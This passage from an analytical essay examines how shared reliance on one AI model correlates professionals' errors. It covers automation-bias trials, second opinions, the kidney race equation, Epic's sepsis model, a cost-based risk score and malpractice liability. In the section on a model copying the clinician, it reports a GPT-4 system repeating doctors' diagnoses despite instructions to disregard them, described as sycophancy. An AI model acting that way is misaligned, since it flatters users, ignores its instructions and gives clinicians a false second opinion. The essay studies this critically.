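The formula assumes that doctors are as likely to adopt a wrong answer as a right one, but competent doctors should adopt wrong answers less often. Suppose they adopt 90% of the model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that the model and doctors working alone still each have a 5% error rate. The doctors then adopt 87.5% of the model's answers overall, for which the formula gives a correlation of 0.77. The actual correlation is 0.34, and each doctor's error rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. Estimating the correlation from a usage log of accepted answers could therefore greatly overstate it.

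A better estimate of *d* is people's error rate when the model is wrong minus their error rate when it is right. In the simple case these rates are *d* + (1 − *d*)*p* and (1 − *d*)*p*, so the difference is *d*.

The average rate at which doctors adopt a model's mistakes can also understate how often they make the same mistake. Suppose half of a model's mistakes are plausible enough that 80% of doctors adopt each one, and the other half are so obvious that no doctor does. Doctors then adopt 40% of the mistakes on average. Two doctors deciding independently would both adopt 32% of the mistakes, compared with 16% if every mistake were equally convincing.

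The formula also treats unaided judgments as independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Let *h* be the correlation between two unaided doctors and *g* the correlation between an unaided doctor and a model. The full expression is then

correlation = *d*²*r* + 2*d*(1 − *d*)*g* + (1 − *d*)²*h*

If *r* = 0.6, *g* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.2, the correlation is 0.42 when *d* is 0.8, not much above the simple formula's 0.38. When *d* is 0.2, the correlation is 0.18, slightly below the 0.20 for doctors who use no model. Occasional deference to different models can therefore slightly reduce the correlation between a profession's errors, and only heavier deference increases it much.

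### Experiments with planted errors

The most direct way to test whether people follow a model when it is wrong is to give them wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, graders didn't know which group a doctor was in.

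Doctors with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with the flawed set, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on these, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on reasoning and 37 points lower on diagnostic accuracy in the affected cases. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger. But no group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

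An older experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), shows how experience changes the effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
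|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists at every experience level were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare them with radiologists working without AI, so it is unclear how many of these mammograms they would have misjudged anyway.

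*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to well below that baseline.

A model's error may carry over into human decisions partly because people look less carefully when the model has flagged nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A radiologist in that position might still believe she had judged the scan for herself.

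Researchers planted far more errors in these experiments than a good product would make. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the existing studies don't establish how much harm relying on AI does or how long it lasts. It also reports a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Following a tool can therefore help patients overall even if its users rarely catch its mistakes.

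### When the model copies the clinician

Errors can also pass from the clinician to the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and the other entered their own first.

In this trial, the model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in nearly half of cases when it answered second, but hardly ever when it answered first. Its recommended next steps included all of the clinician's in 52% of cases when it answered second and 24% when it answered first. The model was sometimes influenced by the clinician's answer even though it was instructed to disregard it. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which training on human ratings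 can encourage. They planned this analysis after the trial and examined only a small sample of cases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Suppose a clinician and a model are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. If the model instead copies the clinician's answer 45% of the time, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, and their errors on the same case have a correlation of 0.45. This makes the model a poor second opinion, but it doesn't make every doctor wrong about the same type of case, because the model copies a different clinician's errors each time.

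A clinician may not realize that the AI is repeating her own view. In both groups, more than 95% of participants agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

The trial's main result still favoured AI. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI answered second and 85% when it answered first, while the AI alone averaged 87%. When doctors answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

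### Evidence that people hold back

Some professionals defer too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Yet seeing its estimates didn't improve the radiologists' average performance, and it narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by only 18%.

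An ideal radiologist would give a weight of 1 both to her own evidence and to whatever the AI adds. The researchers estimated that radiologists behaved as if they gave 0.88 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI has separate evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. She should raise her estimate to 71%, but with those weights she would raise it only to 35%. Giving the AI too little weight reduces both the benefit of its good advice and the harm from its bad advice.

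The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If a misleading shadow influences both, the radiologist counts it twice. In the researchers' analysis, this mistake explains why AI estimates in the middle of the range made radiologists less accurate; underweighting alone would not have done so.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. In the terms used here, *d* would be 1 for some cases and 0 for others. This division would be accurate, but hospitals using the same AI would all repeat its mistakes on the cases they left to it.

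Doctors also gained little from GPT-4 in an earlier trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Those with access to the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suspected that the doctors lacked skill in prompting the model, so scepticism may not be the whole explanation. According to an essay quoted by Medical Economics, roughly 75% of studies on the topic find that people distrust and override algorithms, and highly trained experts do so most.

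*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looked for signs that human forecasters were copying AI models. Three commercial models had an average error correlation of 0.77 on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, so people who copied any of them would have shared many errors. For 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the study measured whether the community's forecasts moved towards the models'. They did, but mostly because the community's later forecasts and the models' forecasts were both closer to the eventual outcome. After allowing for that, the community had closed an estimated 2.3% of the gap between its forecasts and the models', with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

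That makes wholesale copying unlikely in this group, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as its estimate. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and the community forecast is a median, which might not shift if only a minority copied. The timing is a bigger problem, because the "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when the models in the study, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did not yet exist. Forecasters could have copied only earlier models, so the result is weak evidence about people who consult today's models every day.

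The same study found that, before ChatGPT, the community tended to overestimate the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Five topics are too few to be sure, but models may have learned biases that people already had. If so, some errors that look copied from a model would have happened without it.

The clinical trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists whose patients had used a chatbot with notes by other specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers take as strong evidence against direct copying. But a note with a copied mistake can look much like any other, so the test was better suited to detecting a general change in how doctors worked than an occasional copied mistake.

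### How large deference is

The studies can be put on a rough common scale by assuming that each person either adopted the AI's answer completely or ignored it.

| Study | Basis for the estimate | Implied *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Loss of accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Loss of accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | 0.37 | 0.14 |
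| Qazi and colleagues | Loss of diagnostic accuracy, assigned to the three flawed cases | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Share of the AI's advantage that doctors gained | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Share of the AI's advantage that doctors gained | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Earlier GPT-4 trial | Share of the AI's advantage that doctors gained | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Reduction in the gap between radiologist and AI | 0.18 | 0.03 |

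Only the first three rows come from experiments with planted errors. They suggest that 0.8 is too high for the doctors in those experiments, but even at the lower figure of 0.37, any number of reviewers using one model would be worth no more than about seven independent judgments. The other rows mostly measure how much people relied on advice that was usually good, and those people may have been more selective about bad advice.

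Everett and colleagues tested a redesigned system using the same cases and scoring method as the earlier GPT-4 trial. Doctors using it gained most of the model's advantage, while doctors in the earlier trial had gained almost none. Unless the new design also helped doctors recognize the model's errors, it would have led them to copy more of those errors too. Hospitals have good reason to want such designs, so deference could rise simply because the tools become more useful.

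### What raises or lowers it

Experts are less likely to accept a model's error, partly because they can compare its answer with their own knowledge. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify.

Time pressure and heavy workloads increase over-reliance on AI, according to AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality. Hospitals often introduce AI to save time, and the easiest way to save time is to check its output less. Doctors may also lose skill as they use AI, which gives them more reason to defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which the share of colonoscopies without AI where doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared results before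 and after the change, so something else may have caused the fall.

A good track record has a similar effect. AHRQ warns that people monitor highly reliable systems less carefully. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors adopt 40% of its errors. Each doctor then copies an error in 2% of cases, and two doctors reviewing the same case both copy it in 0.8%. Now suppose a new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but doctors trust it more and adopt 90% of its errors. Each doctor still copies an error in 1.8% of cases, and two doctors both copy it in 1.6%, twice as often as before. These percentages are invented, but they show how a much more accurate model could make a second opinion less useful.

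Deference also depends on who judges first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to judge first or in parallel with the model. Going first may worsen their decisions, because doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. If clinicians go first, the model shouldn't be given their answer, because it may repeat it.

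The legal risk of overriding a customary tool also raises *d*, since a doctor may follow an answer that she thinks is probably wrong. However, Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, as can showing them the probability of each output. The effect of accountability may depend on whether the doctor expects to answer for the quality of her reasoning or only for disagreeing with the tool.

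*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people the AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases their trust in wrong advice.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But because the errors were planted, there was no particular reason to expect the other three models to make them too. If all four models made the same error, the light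 would probably be green for the wrong answer.

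## How a shared error escapes second opinions and peer review

Most of the checks that professions already use depend on disagreement to reveal mistakes. A doctor who has misread a scan may well misread it again, so she usually learns of the mistake when a colleague reads it differently or the patient's later symptoms don't fit the diagnosis. If both doctors used the same AI model and made the same mistake, they agree and nobody looks further. Lawsuits sometimes expose such mistakes, but only after someone has been hurt.

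### What each check depends on

| Check | What raises the alarm | If everyone involved used the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The second doctor reaches a different diagnosis | Both doctors give the model's answer, which reassures the patient |
| Double reading of scans | Two radiologists disagree, and a third decides | Both miss what the model missed, so the scan never reaches the third |
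| Case conference | A colleague suggests that a different decision would have prevented a bad outcome | Colleagues who would have followed the same advice see a reasonable decision and bad luck |
| Opposing counsel | The other side finds a weakness in the argument | Neither side's research turns up the authority that would expose it |
| Comparison between hospitals | One hospital has worse results than the rest | Every hospital has the same problem, so none stands out |

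Unlike a second opinion, a case conference starts from a known bad outcome, so it can uncover a mistake that everyone agreed on at the time. But someone has to connect the outcome to the decision, which is hard if a missed tumour turns up two years later at another hospital.

Comparing hospitals works well for finding the model's errors while only some hospitals use it. Suppose hospitals without the model miss 5% of a certain kind of fracture and hospitals with it miss 8%. An inspector who compared the two groups would see the gap. Once every hospital has adopted the model, they all miss about 8%, and that becomes the national average. The inspector could still compare that figure with earlier years, but only if the hospitals counted their missed fractures then.

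Amoei and colleagues recommend that hospitals treat any disagreement between a clinician and a model as a safety signal and send the case to an independent second clinician. Routinely favoring either judgment would erode the independence that makes the comparison useful. They also warn reviewers against trying to maximize agreement.

### How many mistakes a second reader catches

Suppose a radiologist working alone answers a yes-or-no question about each scan and is wrong 10% of the time. If her errors are independent of her colleague's, she will catch 90% of his mistakes.

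Suppose a professional's mistakes come from an AI model, and a colleague giving a second opinion follows the same wrong advice 80% of the time. She judges for herself in the other 20% of cases and is right in 90% of those, so she catches 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the mistakes. If she followed the wrong advice 40% of the time, which is closer to what the experiments with planted errors found, she would catch 54%.

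Her record as a reviewer might still look good, because she would catch 90% of the mistakes her colleague made without the model's help. If the model is also wrong 10% of the time, and each radiologist adopts its answer in 80% of cases whether it is right or wrong, the share of scans on which they disagree falls from 18% to 6.5%. A hospital manager could easily mistake that drop for an improvement in quality, even though each radiologist is still wrong 10% of the time.

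Asking a different system doesn't always help. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an audit of commercial AI systems from 2020 to 2022. On one set of spoken commands, the three systems failed on 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings, but they did on 12.9%. Someone can try another system when one fails them, as a patient can see a second doctor, but that doesn't help if all of them fail.

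The same study compared AI models with board-certified dermatologists on photographs of skin conditions. Members of each group tended to be right or wrong on the same photographs, and this tendency was stronger among the dermatologists. A second human opinion may therefore be less independent than the 90% figure requires, even when nobody uses AI.

### Invented and omitted precedents

Opposing lawyers make tougher reviewers than colleagues because they gain from finding a mistake. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, and the judge imposed sanctions after the lawyers vouched for the cases. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, another federal judge found nearly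 thirty defective citations in one brief.

An opposing lawyer can check for an invented case by looking up the citation in a legal database. This works even if she used the same model for her own research, because the database doesn't depend on the model.

If a tool omits a relevant precedent, there is no citation to look up. Suppose an appeal court has decided that landlords can't charge a certain fee. A landlord sues a tenant for that fee, and both sides' lawyers use a tool that doesn't retrieve the decision. The tenant's lawyer would cite it, but doesn't know it exists. American professional rules require the landlord's lawyer to disclose controlling precedent that goes directly against her client, but only if she knows about it. The judge may still find the decision if the court does its own research in a different way.

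Suppose two lawyers each miss 10% of relevant precedents, and each relies 80% of the time on the same tool, which also misses 10%. By the earlier formula, they will both miss the same 6.8% of precedents, compared with 1% if their searches were independent.

Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, warns that courts and lawyers who rely on the same system could overlook crucial details, mitigating circumstances or emerging legal trends. He thinks the decline might be too gradual for anyone to notice, and that the resulting decisions could become bad precedents. His argument is theoretical, with no measurements to support it. The effect would be difficult to measure because courts record the invented citations they catch, but nobody lists the precedents that both sides missed. The number of sanctioned lawyers is therefore a poor guide to how often legal AI goes wrong.

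The federal court for northern Texas requires lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose that on its first page. Opponents then know to check the citations. If lawyers also had to name the product, an opponent could choose something else for her own research.

### The chance that anyone notices

A second opinion protects one patient, but when a flaw affects a whole profession, many practitioners also have a chance to discover it, each on a different case. If each of 500 practitioners has an independent 1% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If all 500 have the same blind spot, they will all miss the flaw whenever one of them does, so the chance that anyone notices it stays near 1%.

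A profession can get most of the benefit without everyone working independently. If 25 of the 500 keep an independent view, the chance that at least one notices the error is 22%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%.

Someone who notices a flaw also has to report it. A doctor who sees one odd result may correct it for her patient without telling anyone else. If only one in ten of those who notice a flaw tell the vendor or a regulator, there is only a 39% chance that at least one of 500 independent practitioners will report it. The QRISK2 fault lasted about seven years even though any doctor could have exposed it by checking a score by hand.

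### Race in kidney-function estimates

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how much fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. The best way to measure it is to infuse a chemical such as iothalamate and track how quickly the kidneys clear it. That is too expensive and complicated for routine use, so laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product in the blood.

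One of the standard equations, published in 1999, came from a study called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the equation was based on 1,628 patients, 187 of whom were Black. Study staff decided each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. Black patients had higher creatinine on average, so the researchers multiplied these patients' estimated GFR by 1.18. Later versions of the adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by 21.2% or 15.9%, depending on the equation, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

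With the smaller adjustment, a blood test result that gave a white patient an estimate of 55 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex 64. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months is a standard criterion for chronic kidney disease, so the white patient could get the diagnosis while the Black patient didn't. A second kidney specialist would have used the same equation and got the same number.

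Anyone who read the equation could see the race adjustment. Critics objected that race is a social category that hospitals define inconsistently, and that it has no place in a biological formula. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force spent ten months assessing the alternatives, partly by how well they matched measured GFR. In September 2021 the task force recommended that every American laboratory immediately adopt a new equation without race.

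Researchers could therefore check the equations against measured GFR from the beginning, because measured GFR doesn't depend on any of them. Most practising doctors saw only the estimates. But measured GFR didn't settle the argument. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* notes that including race had made the original equations more accurate. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults.

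People still disagree about whether the old equation was wrong, so this case is weaker evidence about hidden errors than the other two. But it is good evidence that a central correction can be as far-reaching as a central mistake. The correction reached millions of people at once, and if Williams is right, it was itself a mistake.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic had already developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

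Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83% for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 50%. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 and got 63%. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

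The two results differed mainly because the researchers judged the model by a different standard. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, which did little to help those doctors. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored any score that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

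A doctor on the ward could not have worked this out from her own patients. She would have seen plenty of false alarms, but she had no list of the patients the model failed to flag. The researchers needed every patient's scores and outcomes, and a definition of sepsis that didn't come from Epic.

Differences between hospitals helped as well. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% for outside tests of the first version. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. So hospitals that share a model can still have different error rates, and comparing them can expose a flaw, but only if the flaw affects some kinds of patient more than others.

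In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version scored between 82% and 92%, and the old one between 65% and 84%. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, most of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis, but it beat the old version at every site.

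### A risk score that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used scores, using a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

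The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, 46.5% of the automatically selected patients would have been Black, instead of 17.7%.

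The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The algorithm predicted those lower costs accurately and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

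Anyone who tested the score against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Among the highest-scoring 5% of patients, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Buying a rival product might not have helped, because predicting costs was the usual approach across the industry.

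The hospital referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their primary-care doctors for a second check. The doctors saw more information about each patient and considered whether the programme would help. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that this share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen. The doctors therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between those two figures, and even that difference could be due to chance.

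The researchers used diagnoses and laboratory results from the hospital's own files as an independent measure. They could also see the algorithm's inputs and what it was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely can with a commercial product. That let them explain the bias as well as detect it.

### The case for one model that everyone can correct

The risk score also supports the view that a shared error is easier to correct. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new algorithm to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black under the cost algorithm and 26.7% Black under the chronic-conditions algorithm, and both predicted health and costs reasonably well. If thousands of doctors had each underestimated Black patients' needs for their own reasons, no single change could have done as much.

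Shared errors can be easier to see when many hospitals pool their data. Suppose doctors miss a rare heart condition 10% of the time and a new model misses it 30% of the time. A hospital that sees two such patients a year might need decades to be sure something was wrong. But 500 such hospitals together see about 83 of these patients a month. If they all followed the model, they would miss about 25 in the first month instead of the usual eight. Unlike scattered human mistakes, these misses would also point to a single cause.

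For this to work, hospitals have to record the outcomes. The 25 misses appear in the data only if those patients come back, someone makes the right diagnosis, and the hospital links it to the first visit. Wong and colleagues' 2026 study had a related problem, because its definition of sepsis counted only patients who had received antibiotics and had a body-fluid culture. If doctors never recognized or treated a patient's sepsis, the study did not count that patient as a case, so the model's failure to flag the patient could not count as an error.

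Someone also has to look at the data, but health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues (2026). Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital name people who can pause a tool and who must order a new audit after any major update. They also want buyers to insist on access to the logs needed for such an audit.

The hardest condition to meet is probably that the reference standard, the set of answers used to judge the model, must not come from the model. Suppose a hospital uses its radiologists' final reports as the correct answers. Of every 100 tumours, the model misses five, and the radiologists catch only 18% of those, as in the earlier example. The reports then contain about 96 tumours, of which the model missed about one. Its miss rate appears to be about 1% when it is really 5%, and the apparent rate falls further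 as the radiologists defer more to the model.

Sepsis alerts can have the same effect. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that they used the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic had also used to train the new version. The test was independent of Epic's staff and data, but any flaw in the definition would have affected both the model and the test.

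A correction may also take years to reach everyone. In August 2025, about three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, 95 health-care organizations were using that version and more than 100 were still using the first. The kidney task force recommended its new equation for every American laboratory, but *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates* notes that the Global Burden of Disease study for 2021 still used the 2009 equation as its reference. The fix for QRISK2 avoided this delay because it was made centrally, so practices didn't have to choose a new version.

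Updates don't necessarily fix the errors that matter most. Toups and colleagues studied what happened when one of three commercial systems improved. On average, only 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones both other systems had missed, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. One update to Amazon's system for judging the sentiment of text corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong but created 78 new ones.

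Testing also gets harder once hospitals depend on a model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model without showing anyone the alerts, so that the alerts could not influence doctors' decisions. They could not, because the hospitals already relied on the alerts to care for patients. This is another reason to carry out the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose before a model goes into use.

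## Liability and insurance when one error produces thousands of claims

Patients injured by a shared error that second opinions and peer review missed can still sue. A lawsuit is normally a good check because the patient hires an expert who has every reason to disagree with the doctor. But the expert usually has to say that competent colleagues would have done better, which isn't true if the whole profession followed the same model and made the same error.

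### Why nobody may be negligent

If 500 of the ten thousand doctors misjudge the unusual presentation on their own, each injured patient can point to the 9,500 who got it right. Patients lose that comparison if all ten thousand adopt the model's wrong answer. Where courts treat custom as conclusive, a mistake that would be negligent if only a few doctors made it is then not negligent, because the whole profession made it. Lawyers who are paid only if they win would have little reason to take such cases, so the model's error might never come before a court.

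The defence of following professional custom depends partly on how the court describes the custom. Hundreds of law firms that filed too late could say that everyone consults the model about deadlines, but their clients could reply that competent lawyers also read the statute. The defence is strongest for errors that nobody had noticed at the time, because once somebody publicizes a flaw, competent colleagues would stop trusting the model on that point.

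### Helling v. Carey

*Helling v. Carey* (Supreme Court of Washington, 1974) is the best-known example of a court finding a whole specialty's practice inadequate. Barbara Helling first saw the defendants, two eye doctors, in 1959. In October 1968 one of them first measured her eye pressure and found glaucoma, which he thought she had had for at least ten years. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision.

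Experts for both sides agreed that the profession didn't require routine eye pressure tests for patients under 40. Glaucoma affects about one in 25,000 people under 40, compared with 2% to 3% of older people. The doctors won at trial and on the first appeal.

The Supreme Court reversed that result and ordered a new trial only on the amount of damages. It held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law because the test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and could have prevented a devastating injury. The court relied on Learned Hand's statement in *T.J. Hooper* that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

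Justice Utter and two colleagues agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call doctors careless for taking every precaution their profession prescribed. Utter preferred to hold the doctors liable without fault, because they could have prevented the harm and the patient shouldn't have to bear the loss.

The doctors' practice was easier to defend than the judgment suggests. Finding one patient like Helling would take about 25,000 tests. At a hypothetical $10 each, that is $250,000, plus the cost of following up high readings in healthy people. The court didn't calculate this cost, though it might well be worth paying to save someone's sight.

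Washington's legislature soon passed a statute that measured doctors by the skill, care and learning of others in their profession. In 1979, the court in *Gates v. Jensen* held that the *Helling* rule had survived this statute. A later statute required the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider. According to LexPlug's summary, the court in *Harris v. Groth* read this wording as confirming *Helling*. Courts elsewhere didn't follow *Helling* directly, but those in states with a reasonable-care rule could reach similar results.

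*Helling* is a better precedent for AI errors that an obvious precaution would have caught than for subtler ones. Eye doctors already owned the test and gave it to older patients, so the court could name the precaution they should have taken. A court could likewise say that a lawyer should have looked up a deadline. But if a model misreads one rare kind of scan, a radiologist has no cheap test for finding the scans to distrust, and rereading every scan without the model would cancel much of the model's savings.

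### Where the claim goes next

A patient who can't win against the doctor may sue the hospital. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence, but that doesn't help if the employees weren't negligent. The patient could argue instead that the hospital was careless in buying the model or in failing to test it. Other hospitals may have skipped the tests too, but a court might treat the choice to skip them as an ordinary business decision, for which custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive.

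If the hospital pays, its contract with the vendor will probably stop it from recovering the money. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer comparable terms, and several promise to cover customers' copyright and similar claims, but not claims for bodily injury or death. A vendor that builds a medical product on one of these models is itself a customer, so it may recover no more than a year's fees from the developer.

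Suppose a shared error costs 2,000 medical practices $500,000 each, and each practice paid its vendor $6,000 over the past year. If liability is capped at the past year's fees, the practices could recover at most $12 million of their $1 billion in losses, or 1.2%.

The patient never signed that contract, so the cap shouldn't prevent her from suing the vendor directly. The vendor could invoke the learned intermediary rule, which American courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. Under this rule, a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, who are supposed to weigh the risks for each patient. The rule makes less sense for AI if doctors mostly adopt the model's answer. It could still leave the patient with nobody to sue successfully, because the doctor would argue that relying on the model was customary and the vendor would blame the doctor.

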